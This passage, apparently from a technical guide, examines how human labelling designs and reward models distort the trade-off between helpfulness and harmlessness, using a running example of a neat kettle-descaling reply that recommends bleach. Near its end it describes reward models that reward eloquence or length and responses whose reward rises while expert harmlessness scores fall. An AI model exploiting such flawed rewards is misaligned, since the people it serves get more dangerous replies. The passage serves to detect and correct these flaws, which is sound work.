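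The two ratings correlate at 0.38 (0.6/1.6) when one person rates both attributes, because both impressions affect both ratings. Having different people rate them lowers the correlation to 0.19 (0.3/1.6), because only the shared impression then links the ratings. Half of the false correlation remains because someone who judges only the safety of a kettle reply still sees its neat numbered steps.

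To reduce the shared part, the developer has to change what the second person sees or knows. They could show that person a plain list of the reply's instructions without its formatting, or ask a chemist to judge the reply. However, a summary of the reply might leave out a warning.

If a different person judges each attribute, at least two people have to read each response. Nobody weighs the attributes against each other, so the labels contain no evidence about the trade-off rate and the developer has to set it. To learn the rate from labellers instead, the developer can collect overall labels for some of the same pairs, including enough pairs where the attributes favour different responses, and estimate how the overall choice depends on the separate judgements. No published study appears to have compared one labeller judging both attributes with two judging one each for AI responses, so the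 size of the benefit from using separate labellers is unknown.

### Attribute ratings and double counting

Instead of ranking two responses, labellers can rate each one on several scales. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset with such ratings for two responses to each of 10,681 requests. About 1,000 labellers rated helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity from 0 to 4, and at least three of them rated each response.

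To get consistent ratings, NVIDIA clarified its guidelines, removed unreliable labellers and kept the three ratings that agreed best, discarding about half of all ratings. Agreement on helpfulness rose from 0.47 in the first collection to 0.79 in the final data, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Agreement on coherence reached only 0.43.

In the final data, helpfulness and correctness correlate at 0.943. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because accuracy matters more for helpfulness when almost every response is coherent. A halo effect may also have contributed, since the same people gave both ratings. Helpfulness and verbosity correlate at only 0.06, but this is weak evidence against a halo effect because verbosity is not simply good or bad. A reduction in random error could also have raised the correlation between helpfulness and correctness, which was 0.85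 in an earlier version of the dataset with one labeller per response.

To turn the ratings into one reward, the researchers used the formula

reward = 0.65 × helpfulness + 0.8 × correctness + 0.45 × coherence

The researchers chose these weights because they best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models. The trade-off rate therefore came from the researchers and the benchmark, not from the people who rated the responses.

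The weight of 0.65 understates how strongly helpfulness is associated with the reward. In the HelpSteer2 ratings, a response that is one point more helpful is on average about 0.94 points more correct and 0.25 points more coherent. Its reward is therefore about 1.5 points higher.

This becomes double counting when a developer chooses each weight separately and overlooks the overlap. Suppose they want usefulness and harmlessness to matter equally, and add ratings for helpfulness, correctness and harmlessness. If one response scores a point higher than another on both helpfulness and correctness, but 1.5 points lower on harmlessness, its total is 0.5 points higher. If the helpfulness and correctness ratings mostly measure the same quality, counting that quality once would put the response 0.5 points behind.

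The developer can average the two overlapping ratings before adding harmlessness, so that their random errors partly cancel and the quality they share isn't given double weight. Estimating separate weights from overall labels is harder because, with a correlation of 0.943 between the attributes in the pairs, the variance of each estimated weight would be about nine times as large as for unrelated attributes. The developer could also drop one of the ratings. In a later NVIDIA experiment, a reward model trained only on helpfulness scored 93.0% on RewardBench, compared with 92.4% for one trained on all five attributes. The difference is small, and RewardBench doesn't measure whether the trade-off rate is right.

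HelpSteer2 has no harmlessness rating, and NVIDIA excluded unsafe content from it, but a reward model trained on it still scored 92.8% on RewardBench's safety tests. Wang and colleagues think this may reflect an implicit association between helpful responses and safety. That association works on the benchmark, but a labeller makes the same one when they trust a neat reply that recommends cleaning a kettle with bleach.

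### Multiplying scores instead of adding them

Developers seldom publish the exact questions they ask labellers, so their current practice is hard to survey. OpenAI's paper *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes one recent alternative to adding scores, which the company used to train GPT-5 to respond to risky requests. Earlier training taught models to decide from the request whether to comply or refuse. The new approach scores the response itself for helpfulness and for how well it follows a written safety policy, then multiplies the two scores. A response can also earn helpfulness points by explaining a refusal and offering safe alternatives.

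If both scores run from 0 to 1, complete instructions for murder might score 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0. A bare refusal with scores of 0.1 and 1 would get 0.1. A "hostage negotiator" reply with scores of 0.6 and 1 would get 0.6, so training would favour it over the other two.

Multiplication also makes the trade-off rate depend on the response. For small changes, one unit of safety is worth h/s units of helpfulness, where h and s are the helpfulness and safety scores. To keep the same product, a response with 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for safety must gain two units of helpfulness for each unit of safety it loses. If the scores were reversed, it would need to gain only half a unit. The developer controls the rate through the policy and the formula, and labellers influence it only through any judgements used to produce the scores.

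The formula cannot correct a mistaken score. Suppose the kettle reply with bleach deserves 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for safety, while a vaguer reply deserves 0.5 and 1. The correct rewards are the products, 0.18 and 0.5. If the judge overlooks half of the harm and gives the first reply 0.6 for safety, its reward rises to 0.54, which is higher than the vaguer reply's.

### Asking for reasons

Asking labellers to explain their choices in writing can show which attributes they had in mind. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) published labellers' preferences between responses in HelpSteer2, along with their reasons. After rating two responses, labellers said which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie, and explained why.

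The choices contained some information that the ratings lacked. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness rating, labellers still showed a consistent preference for one of them. The researchers left 22% of all pairs out of training because the labellers' preferences averaged about zero. Some of these may have been conflict pairs, on which people with different priorities would probably disagree.

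The researchers then trained models to choose between two responses, either with or without writing a reason first. The table shows how often each model chose correctly on RewardBench.

| Type of test | Trained on reasons and choices | Trained on choices only |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.4% | 96.1% |
| Hard chat comparisons | 82.2% | 80.0% |
| Safety | 90.9% | 93.1% |
| Maths and code | 84.9% | 90.9% |
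| Average | 88.1% | 90.0% |

The labellers' reasons lowered the average score, mostly because of maths and code, where the labellers had no special expertise. The reasons seem to have helped with hard chat comparisons, which most resembled the labellers' own task. Wang and colleagues note that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed structure, so a different design could give a different result.

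A developer can also use labellers' reasons just to extend the list of attributes, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest. Labellers still set the trade-off rate through their overall choices.

### Asking about each feature

More structured questions ask which response is better on each feature. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested this with pictures of mushrooms that varied in six features, such as colour, smell and weight. A person might say they prefer mushroom A overall and for its colour, but prefer B's smell. The reward model learns from all these answers together.

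A second version of the method also asks people to describe which features mattered to their choice, and assumes that any feature they don't mention was irrelevant. If someone prefers A to B because of A's colour, the method creates a new pair by swapping an unmentioned feature, such as how heavy each item is, and keeps the label "A". One answer can produce many training examples.

Peng and colleagues tested the method with 36 people, 12 for each type of question, and each person answered 30 questions. Reward models trained on the richest answers learned more from the same number of pairs than those trained on overall choices, especially when only one or a few features mattered.

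People who judged every feature took longer and found the task harder than those who gave only overall choices. Those who also described the important features did not take significantly longer than the overall-choice group. This is surprising because they had the most to do. However, groups of 12 are too small to rule out a real increase in effort.

The experiment provides little evidence about labellers' mistakes, because the researchers gave participants the reward function and taught them to calculate each mushroom's score from it. All the features were also visible, so nobody had to infer one from another.

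Treating unmentioned features as irrelevant would be risky for AI responses. Suppose a labeller prefers the neat kettle reply with bleach to a vague, safe one, and gives "clear steps" as the reason. The method would move the bleach to the vague reply and add a new pair, in which the neat, safe reply beats the vague one with bleach. The new label is correct, but the two pairs together imply that the labeller doesn't care about the bleach, even if they only overlooked it. Peng and colleagues also acknowledge that swapping a quality such as toxicity between two texts may be difficult.

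As with written reasons, labellers' overall choices still set the trade-off rate. An answer about a single feature shows which response the labeller thinks is better on that feature, but not how much the feature matters. Feature-level questions could still help a developer discover that labellers had missed a conflict, for example if labellers say that the bleach reply is the safer one.

### Training labellers and showing them hidden facts

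Another approach is to change how labellers reach their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can learn to choose the way a reward-learning method assumes they do. Participants compared two routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. The vehicle lost a point for each move and gained points for collecting coins and reaching its destination.

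One method assumes that people compare the points each route collects, and another that they compare each route's regret, the number of points lost by not making the best possible moves. A short route that picks up a coin may earn more points during the clip, while a route heading for a large reward beyond the end of the clip may have lower regret.

In the first experiment, the researchers displayed either the points or the regret next to each route, without telling participants to use the figure. 39 people saw points, 43 saw regret and 42, the control group, saw neither. Choices in both groups that saw a figure fit the corresponding assumption significantly better than the control group's choices did (p < 0.01 for both). Rewards learned from these choices also led to near-optimal behaviour more often at almost every training set size.

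In the second experiment, participants learned to calculate either points or regret themselves, with ten participants in each condition and 50 pairs per person. Training again made choices fit each assumption better (p < 0.01). But the rewards learned from the group trained on points were comparatively poor, so making labellers' choices fit the assumed model does not always improve the learned reward.

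When participants trained in one game and then made choices in another, the effect persisted for points but not for regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that regret was too tiring to calculate after learning a second game, and participants in that group did report more trouble focusing. Changing only the wording of the question had significant effects in some settings but not others.

These tasks are very different from ordinary labelling. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the assumptions largely disappear when people compare single responses from a language model. The first experiment is the most relevant, because it shows that people use a fact they are shown even without being told to. For the kettle reply, the equivalent would be a note that mixing bleach and vinegar releases chlorine gas.

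Such a note would increase k, the share of harmlessness that the labeller sees. In the earlier illustration, with true weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness and b at 0.5, the reward model favoured the bleach reply when k was 0.5. Raising k to 0.9 would produce learned weights of 0.62 and 0.36, and the learned reward would then fall by 0.1 for the bleach reply, as it should. The note has to raise k above 0.8 to achieve this, so a vague warning might not be enough.

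Showing the labeller a fact is better than showing a verdict such as "safety: 2 out of 10", because the labeller can then decide how much the danger matters without being given the expert's opinion. An incorrect note would mislead all labellers in the same direction and might raise agreement between them. The main drawback is that an expert has to check the responses, though a developer could limit this to pairs where a hidden harm is plausible.

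Training costs less per pair because a labeller can apply it many times. A useful exercise would show labellers neat but dangerous replies and tell them the correct answer after each judgement, because feedback about how cues relate to the hidden quality was the most effective kind in Karelaia and Hogarth's review. Labellers still set the trade-off rate if the training covers only how to recognise harm, but the developer sets it if the training also teaches them which response to prefer.

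### Asking for the trade-off rate directly

None of the questions so far asks people for the trade-off rate itself. Decision analysts use a method called swing weighting for this purpose. It asks people to compare the value of improving each attribute from a poor level to a good one. For the kettle replies, it could work like this:

1. Describe the worst and best level of each attribute. Helpfulness might run from 0 (does not answer the question) to 4 (solves the problem completely), and harmlessness from 0 (could put someone in hospital) to 2 (no foreseeable injury).
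2. Ask the person to imagine a reply at the worst level of both attributes, and to choose which one they would raise to its best level first.
3. Give that improvement 100 points, and ask how many points the other improvement deserves.
4. Divide each answer by the length of its scale.

Suppose a labeller is offered a two-unit improvement in harmlessness and a four-unit improvement in helpfulness. They would improve harmlessness first, so that improvement gets 100 points, and they give the helpfulness improvement 40. Each unit of harmlessness is then worth 100/2 = 50 points and each unit of helpfulness 40/4 = 10 points, so one unit of harmlessness is worth five units of helpfulness.

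The labeller's answer is meaningful only for the ranges described. If the worst level of harmlessness were 1 (mild skin irritation) instead of 0, the improvement would be half as large and, assuming that each step on the scale matters equally, should be worth 50 points compared with 40 for helpfulness. A labeller who still answered 100 and 40 because "safety matters more" would double the trade-off rate to ten. For the same reason, a developer should not ask how important safety is "in general".

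Swing weighting measures what people value separately from what they notice, because the question states how harmful the reply is. A person who would overlook the bleach in a real response can still say how much they mind it. The method needs only a few questions per person, and the developer can put them to users or the public as well as to labellers. The people who answer set the trade-off rate openly, though the developer influences it by choosing the descriptions and combining the answers. As with labels, an average can misrepresent a group whose members have opposite priorities.

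The method has limits too. Because of the prominence effect, a person's swing weights may differ from the weights implied by their choices, even if they made no mistake in either task. The calculation also assumes that each attribute adds to a response's value independently of the others. This assumption can fail for dangerous requests, where more help can make a response worse, so the developer would need separate questions for different kinds of request. And "could put someone in hospital" covers many different responses, so someone still has to judge how harmful each actual response is.

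A developer can test the weights from swing weighting by using them to predict a labeller's choices in conflict pairs whose attributes an expert has checked and described to the labeller. If the predictions are wrong, people may weigh attributes differently when choosing than when answering direct questions, or a weighted sum may be the wrong model. No published study appears to have used swing weighting to train a reward model for a language model.

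### Comparing the options

A developer can combine several of these designs. When labellers are likely to miss a harm, the most direct remedy is to show them the relevant facts. The developer can then use separate labels to train the model to recognise each attribute, and use either swing weights or overall labels on a smaller set of conflict pairs as evidence about the trade-off rate.

| Design | Error it reduces | Who sets the trade-off rate | Cost | Strength of evidence |
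|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall label with a written rule | Inconsistent priorities | Developer, with labellers interpreting vague terms | Low | Weak: OpenAI used it without reporting a comparison |
| Separate labels from one person | Confusion about how to resolve conflicts | Developer | Several judgements per pair | Moderate for higher agreement, weak for less halo |
| Separate labels from different people | Personal impressions that affect both ratings | Developer | At least two readers per response | Weak: no direct test on AI responses |
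| Ratings on several attributes | Uncertainty about why a response scored well | Developer, through the weights or formula | High: several ratings, many of them discarded | Moderate for benchmark accuracy, none for trade-offs |
| Written reasons | Attributes missing from the developer's list | Labellers | Extra writing and reading | Mixed: lower average accuracy when used for training |
| Feature-level questions | Uncertainty about which features matter | Labellers | More effort, especially with many features | Weak for text: 36 people judged mushrooms with a given reward |
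| Training labellers | Misreading cues or the task | Labellers, or the developer if training covers priorities | Training time and fatigue | Weak for text: ten people per condition in a grid task, with mixed transfer |
| Showing hidden facts | Overlooked harms and errors | Labellers | Expert checks | Moderate in a grid task with about 40 people per condition, untested here for text |
| Swing weighting | Mistaking an overlooked harm for a low value on safety | The people asked, with the developer choosing ranges | A few careful questions per person | Weak for reward models: no direct test |

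## Checking labels and reward models for distorted trade-offs

A reward model fitted to distorted labels can still pass any test that uses more labels of the same kind, so a developer needs evidence from outside those labels to find the distortion. Most of the checks below get this evidence by having a qualified person score the attributes of a few hundred responses. For example, a chemist could score replies about descaling kettles.

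### Comparing ratings with expert scores

If labellers rate helpfulness and harmlessness separately, the developer can start by calculating how strongly the two ratings correlate, and how strongly the chemist's two scores correlate for the same responses. The correlation should be no stronger in the labellers' ratings than in the chemist's scores.

In fact they should correlate less, because random errors weaken a correlation. Without a halo effect, the expected correlation between one labeller's two ratings is

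expert correlation × √(agreement on helpfulness × agreement on harmlessness)

where agreement is the correlation between two labellers' ratings of the same attribute. If the chemist's scores correlate at 0.3 and both agreement figures are 0.64, the expected correlation is 0.19. A correlation of 0.5 would be a clear warning, and even 0.3, which matches the chemist's figure, would be too high. The formula is also lenient, because any halo effect that labellers share raises their agreement and therefore the expected correlation.

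A regression can show whether helpfulness influences the harmlessness ratings. The developer predicts each harmlessness rating from the chemist's scores for both attributes, with everything on the same scale. Among replies that the chemist considers equally harmless, the more helpful ones should not get higher harmlessness ratings. Suppose the rating rises by 0.5 for each point in the chemist's harmlessness score and by 0.25 for each point in the chemist's helpfulness score. In the earlier illustration, these two numbers are k and (1 − k) × b, so k and b are both 0.5.

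This regression cannot distinguish a deliberate inference from a halo effect. It also needs accurate expert scores. If the chemist overlooks some harms and the two attributes really are correlated, the regression will attribute to helpfulness the differences in harmlessness that the chemist missed, and careful labellers will look biased.

A developer without an expert can plant responses that have one obvious fault and check whether labellers also give them lower ratings on unrelated attributes. Hosking and colleagues, for example, planted answers to the wrong request.

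### Residual halo

Researchers also estimate halo from the ratings alone. They predict each rating from the response's overall quality, the rater's strictness and how hard it is to score well on that attribute, then subtract the prediction from the actual rating to get a residual. The residuals for two attributes correlate if, for example, raters who mark an essay's grammar higher than predicted also tend to mark its argument higher than predicted. Residual halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of attributes.

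In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) used this measure to audit 12 AI models that score essays. Their average residual halo was 0.26 on Portuguese essays, compared with 0.15 for trained human raters on two sets of English essays. The models' higher average could reflect the different essays and criteria, so Sunkavalli had 11 of the models score the English essays on the human raters' criteria and analysed all the ratings together.

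| Residual halo | First set of English essays | Second set of English essays |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters, analysed alone | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.26 |
| The same human raters, analysed with the AI models | 0.36 and 0.47 | 0.53 and 0.59 |
| AI models in the joint analysis (median) | 0.19 | 0.37 |

The people now seemed to have more halo than most of the models, although only the estimate of each essay's overall quality had changed. There were 11 models and two people, so the models' scores probably dominated that estimate. When a person liked an essay more than the models did, all of that person's ratings for it would be higher than predicted, which counts as halo under this measure. Sunkavalli concludes that values from studies with different calibrations or criteria cannot be compared, and that it is still unresolved whether AI models have more halo than people.

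An impression that all labellers share lowers residual halo, so a low value does not rule out a shared mistake. For example, if all labellers think neat replies about kettles are better in every way, the analysis will treat neatness as part of overall quality and remove it.

The measure is still useful for comparisons within one dataset and one analysis. A labeller whose residual halo is far above that of colleagues doing the same work is worth checking, as are new guidelines that raise it for everyone. The measure works best with several attributes and several labellers per response. With one labeller and two attributes, the residuals are always opposites. For example, subtracting the average of 3 from ratings of 4 and 2 leaves +1 and −1.

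When Sunkavalli had six cheaper AI models score each criterion in a separate request, median residual halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16. For human labellers, the closest equivalent would be to rate all the replies for helpfulness in one session and for harmlessness in another, but the audit tested only AI models.

### Recovering a labeller's weights

Labellers who only choose between responses produce no ratings to correlate. The developer can instead estimate their attribute weights from conflict pairs, using the chemist's scores and a logistic regression:

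log-odds of choosing A = w₁ × (A's helpfulness − B's) + w₂ × (A's harmlessness − B's)

The pairs must differ in how much helpfulness a labeller gives up by choosing the more harmless response. Suppose two labellers each judge 100 pairs in which response A is one unit more harmless than response B. B is one unit more helpful in 50 of the pairs and three units more helpful in the other 50.

| | Chose A when B was one unit more helpful | Chose A when B was three units more helpful | Weight on helpfulness | Weight on harmlessness |
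|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 31 of 50 | 19 of 50 | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Ben | 25 of 50 | 13 of 50 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Ana's log-odds of choosing A are 0.49 in the first half and −0.49 in the second. Two extra units of helpfulness lowered them by 0.98, so her weight on helpfulness, w₁, is 0.49. Her log-odds in the first half equal w₂ − w₁, so her weight on harmlessness, w₂, is 0.98. She would give up two units of helpfulness for one of harmlessness, while Ben would give up only one.

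These estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Ana's weight on harmlessness runs from about 0.1 to 1.9, which easily includes Ben's weight. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many choices. With less data, estimating weights for groups of labellers is safer, as is fitting everyone together and pulling each person's weights towards the group average.

Ben may give harmlessness a lower weight because he cares less about harm, which is not a bad result in itself, but he may also have missed some of the harm. To check whether he did, the developer can add notes about hidden harms to a random half of the pairs and estimate the weights separately for the pairs with and without notes.

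In the earlier illustration, complete notes would change the mistaken labeller's weights on helpfulness and harmlessness from 0.7 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4. Such a large change in the trade-off rate suggests that the original labels were distorted. The developer can also use the weights to calculate the labeller's beliefs. Here k is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5, and the extra 0.1 on helpfulness equals (1 − k) × b × 0.4, so b is also 0.5. The developer should compare the trade-off rates before comparing the weights, because notes may also make choices more consistent, which would raise both weights.

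### Repeated pairs and drift

Labellers' priorities and attention may change over time. A simple check is to show some pairs twice, without telling the labellers, and compare their choices. A labeller who always trusts neat formatting will also choose consistently, so passing this check doesn't show that the choices are correct.

Asking labellers to confirm or explain an earlier choice is a weaker check. Wu found in *Aligning to Illusions* that people seldom notice when a response they rejected is shown as their choice. In 21% of these cases, participants justified the choice with details from the rejected response. In another 34.5%, they described the response they had chosen, apparently without noticing that it was no longer on the screen. Most of the other explanations were too vague to match to either response. Participants saw only one response on the page, so people who could see both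 might notice the swap more often.

Changes that affect many labellers at once are harder to detect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress or repeated exposure to distressing material could shift what labellers prefer, for example towards responses that offer immediate emotional support. The paper presents this as a hypothesis and reports no original data. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, not from comparing AI responses.

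A small shift in labellers' judgement could affect the reward model. If 20% of labels come from people under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose the supportive response, that response's overall share of choices rises by 3 points. A rise from 50% to 53%, for example, leads a reward model that fits these choices to give the response about 0.12 more reward. Averaging more labels does not remove the shift, because the errors all go in the same direction. Checks of agreement between labellers can also miss it if their judgements shift together.

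Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk recommend looking for preferences that drift during a session, or that change across many labellers when the guidelines change. The developer has to rule out ordinary causes, such as a new model writing the responses, and can do so by inserting the same set of pairs into the labelling work at random times. Sunkavalli had AI models rescore a fixed set of 20 essays after a version update, and this detected four of five changes in strictness at least 86% of the time.

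A choice between two responses gives less information than an essay score. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 53%, a developer would need about 4,400 independent labels from each period. A fixed set of pairs will therefore reveal only large shifts. It may be more informative to compare how much weight labellers give to length or neat formatting early and late in their sessions, because tired labellers may rely more on these cues.

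### Conflict within a dataset

The next check measures how strongly the labels for different attributes pull a reward model in different directions. Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hummer*, call their measure alignment dimension conflict and calculate it in four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the whole dataset and record its accuracy on each attribute.
2. Make one copy of the model per attribute, and train each copy further on that attribute's labels alone.
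3. Record how many percentage points of accuracy each copy loses on the other attributes, counting any gain as zero.
4. Square these losses and average them.

If two attributes lose 8 and 10 points, the measure is the mean of the squared losses, (64 + 100)/2, or 82. It was 85 for Bai and colleagues' dataset, 67 for UltraFeedback and 11 for Hummer, which was built to have little conflict.

A high value can occur even when labellers judged every attribute correctly. The attributes may really conflict in the responses, or the developer may have collected labels for each attribute on a different kind of request, as Bai and colleagues did. A reward model that is too small to represent the attributes separately could also produce a high value.

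A low value can also be misleading. If labellers copied their helpfulness answers into the harmlessness question, the two sets of labels would be identical. Further training on one would then not reduce accuracy on the other, and the dataset would appear free of conflict.

The low value for Hummer has a different cause. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 choose six attributes that rarely conflict (accuracy, conciseness, depth, empathy, tone and specificity) and assign each pair of responses to the attribute on which they differed most. Harmlessness is not one of the six. This approach may suit a developer who wants to improve one attribute without damaging the others, but it doesn't show how people trade helpfulness against harmlessness.

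The measure is therefore most useful when compared with expert scores for the same responses. If experts find many conflict pairs but the measure is close to zero, labellers may have missed the conflicts. If experts find few such pairs but the measure is high, the developer should first check whether the labels for each attribute come from different kinds of request.

### What a reward model rewards

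Once the reward model exists, the developer can estimate its weights in much the same way as a labeller's. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, did this for two public reward models, an earlier one and a later one that had also trained on Bai and colleagues' dataset. They used GPT-4 Turbo to mark which of 19 features each response in that dataset had. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were intended, and the other 17, which they call spoiler features, included eloquence and a positive tone.

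They then used a regression to predict the reward from these features, adjusting for each prompt. A feature's coefficient, which they call its imprint, is how much higher the reward is when the feature is present and the others stay the same. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 in the earlier model and 2.09 in the later one, so the later model had learned to reward harmless responses. The imprint of eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. In the later model, eloquence could still offset almost two fifths of the reward that a response lost by being harmful.

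Labellers may enjoy good writing, so a positive imprint for eloquence is not always an error. To find its source, the developer can run the same regression on the labellers' choices. If the choices favour eloquence as strongly as the reward model does, the model has learned that preference from the labels. Otherwise, the model is probably rewarding eloquence in place of something else that labellers wanted.

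The method works poorly for strongly correlated attributes, which are the ones that most need checking. Revel and colleagues left out any feature whose correlation with the others would multiply the variance of its coefficient by more than five. For helpfulness and correctness in the HelpSteer2 ratings, the factor is about nine. A developer following this rule would drop one of them, and the coefficient of the other would then reflect the effects of both. The solution is to calculate imprints on a balanced set of responses.

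The feature labels are another weak point. On a 1% sample, other language models' labels mostly agreed with GPT-4 Turbo's for harmlessness but hardly at all for eloquence or tone, so the eloquence figures could change with a different labelling model.

The later reward model's ranking differed from the human choice on 26% of pairs, and some of those human choices may have been mistakes. Where GPT-4 Turbo's feature labels favoured one response, they matched the human choice in 86% of the pairs where both reward models also matched it, but in only 34% of the pairs where neither did. However, language models may also share errors about what is helpful.

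Revel and colleagues also had a language model reword a sample of responses without changing their meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. When the rewording made the preferred response less positive in tone, the odds that the reward model would switch to the wrong response rose by about 13%. A developer can run the same test for any cue that labellers should ignore, and it is a bad result if rewards change when only the wording does.

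### Reward models with several outputs

Some reward models score each attribute separately, which should make them easier to check. ArmoRM, a public example, combines the scores from 19 outputs, called heads, into one reward. According to an informal analysis posted on a forum in 2026, its helpfulness and correctness heads correlated at 0.94 across 1,600 responses from Bai and colleagues' dataset, and its safety and honesty heads at 0.86.

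These correlations could come from the responses themselves, since a wrong answer is rarely helpful. They could also come from a halo effect in the training ratings, or from a reward model that cannot separate the attributes. The human ratings in HelpSteer2 show almost the same correlation between helpfulness and correctness, but they cover different responses and may also contain a halo effect.

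The same analysis tested the heads on HelpSteer2 pairs that differed mainly in one rating. The verbosity head picked the more verbose response 95% of the time, so the reward model could clearly detect verbosity. The helpfulness head picked the more helpful response only 67% of the time, while the safety head picked the more helpful response 71% of the time. With 200 pairs, that gap could be due to chance, but a helpfulness head should do clearly better than a safety head on this test.

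To find the source, the developer needs three correlations for the same responses. The figures below are invented, for a case where random error is small.

| Expert scores | Labellers' ratings | Reward model's outputs | Likely source of the high correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The responses |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | The labels |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | The reward model |

Nobody appears to have published expert scores for the responses in the forum analysis, so the cause of the 0.94 remains unknown.

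### Why test accuracy misses the problem

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it agrees with labels it was not trained on. Wu showed how little developers can learn from this agreement rate. Wu trained reward models on Bai and colleagues' dataset after randomly swapping some of the training labels, but left the test labels unchanged. The table shows results for the smaller of two models.

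| Training labels swapped | Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | Correlation between reward and length |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 30% | 4.5 | 0.29 |

Accuracy was still above 61% with 30% of the labels swapped. But swapping about 16% was enough to halve the average difference in reward between preferred and rejected responses, and the model increasingly favoured long responses. For the larger model, that difference halved when about 33% of the labels were swapped.

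Accuracy held up because random swaps weaken preferences without reversing them. If 73% of labellers prefer A and the developer swaps 30% of the labels at random, 59% of the labels still favour A. Most labels will favour A at any random swap rate below half, so a reward model with enough data can still learn the right ranking.

Misjudgements caused by correlated attributes are systematic, so they can reverse a preference. In the earlier illustration, labellers who missed half of the harm chose the kettle reply with the bleach 57% of the time, up from 45%.

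This kind of error can have even less effect on overall accuracy than random swaps. When the attributes correlate at 0.5 in the responses, the mistaken labeller's reward model ranks only about 6% of pairs wrongly, and most of those are close calls. When tested on choices by people who see every harm, it would lose about half a percentage point of accuracy, less than Wu's model lost with 10% of its labels swapped. But it would lose 10 points on pairs like the one with the bleach.

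In a test closer to this situation, Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest difference in reward, rather than on pairs chosen at random. The smaller model then disagreed with the model trained on the original labels on 40% of the test pairs, compared with 23% when he reversed the pairs with the largest differences. Conflict pairs are often close calls, so errors concentrated on them could do similar damage.

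The developer should therefore report accuracy separately for conflict pairs, as in Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's test, and use labels from people who know about the hidden harms. A reward model has not learned the trade-off if it does well overall but no better than guessing on these pairs.

Another test is to have the reward model select responses. Wu generated 64 responses to each of 200 requests and had each reward model pick the best from samples of increasing size. As the samples grew, each model scored its selections higher, even when half of its training labels had been swapped. However, the model trained on the original labels scored the half-swapped model's selections no higher than random responses. A developer can repeat this test and have experts score the selected kettle replies for each attribute. If the reward keeps rising while the experts' harmlessness scores fall, training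 an AI system on that reward will probably make its replies more dangerous.

### Checklist

| Check | Bad result | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Compare labellers' ratings with expert scores | Ratings correlate more strongly than the experts' scores can explain | Show labellers the facts they are missing, or have different people judge each attribute |
| Compare residual halo within one analysis | One labeller or one version of the guidelines stands out | Review those ratings against expert scores |
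| Estimate weights with and without notes on hidden harms | The trade-off rate changes a lot | Include the notes when collecting training labels |
| Repeat the same pairs over time | Choices shift although the pairs are the same | Find when the shift began and label affected pairs again |
| Measure conflict within the dataset | The result disagrees with experts' view of how often the attributes conflict | Check how the requests were sampled, then check the labels |
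| Estimate the reward model's weights on balanced responses | The trade-off rate is wrong, or length or tone earns reward by itself | Run the same regression on the labellers' choices |
| Test on conflict pairs with well-informed labels | Accuracy is close to guessing | Add conflict pairs to the training data |
| Select the best of many responses | Reward rises while expert scores fall | Correct the reward model before using it for training |
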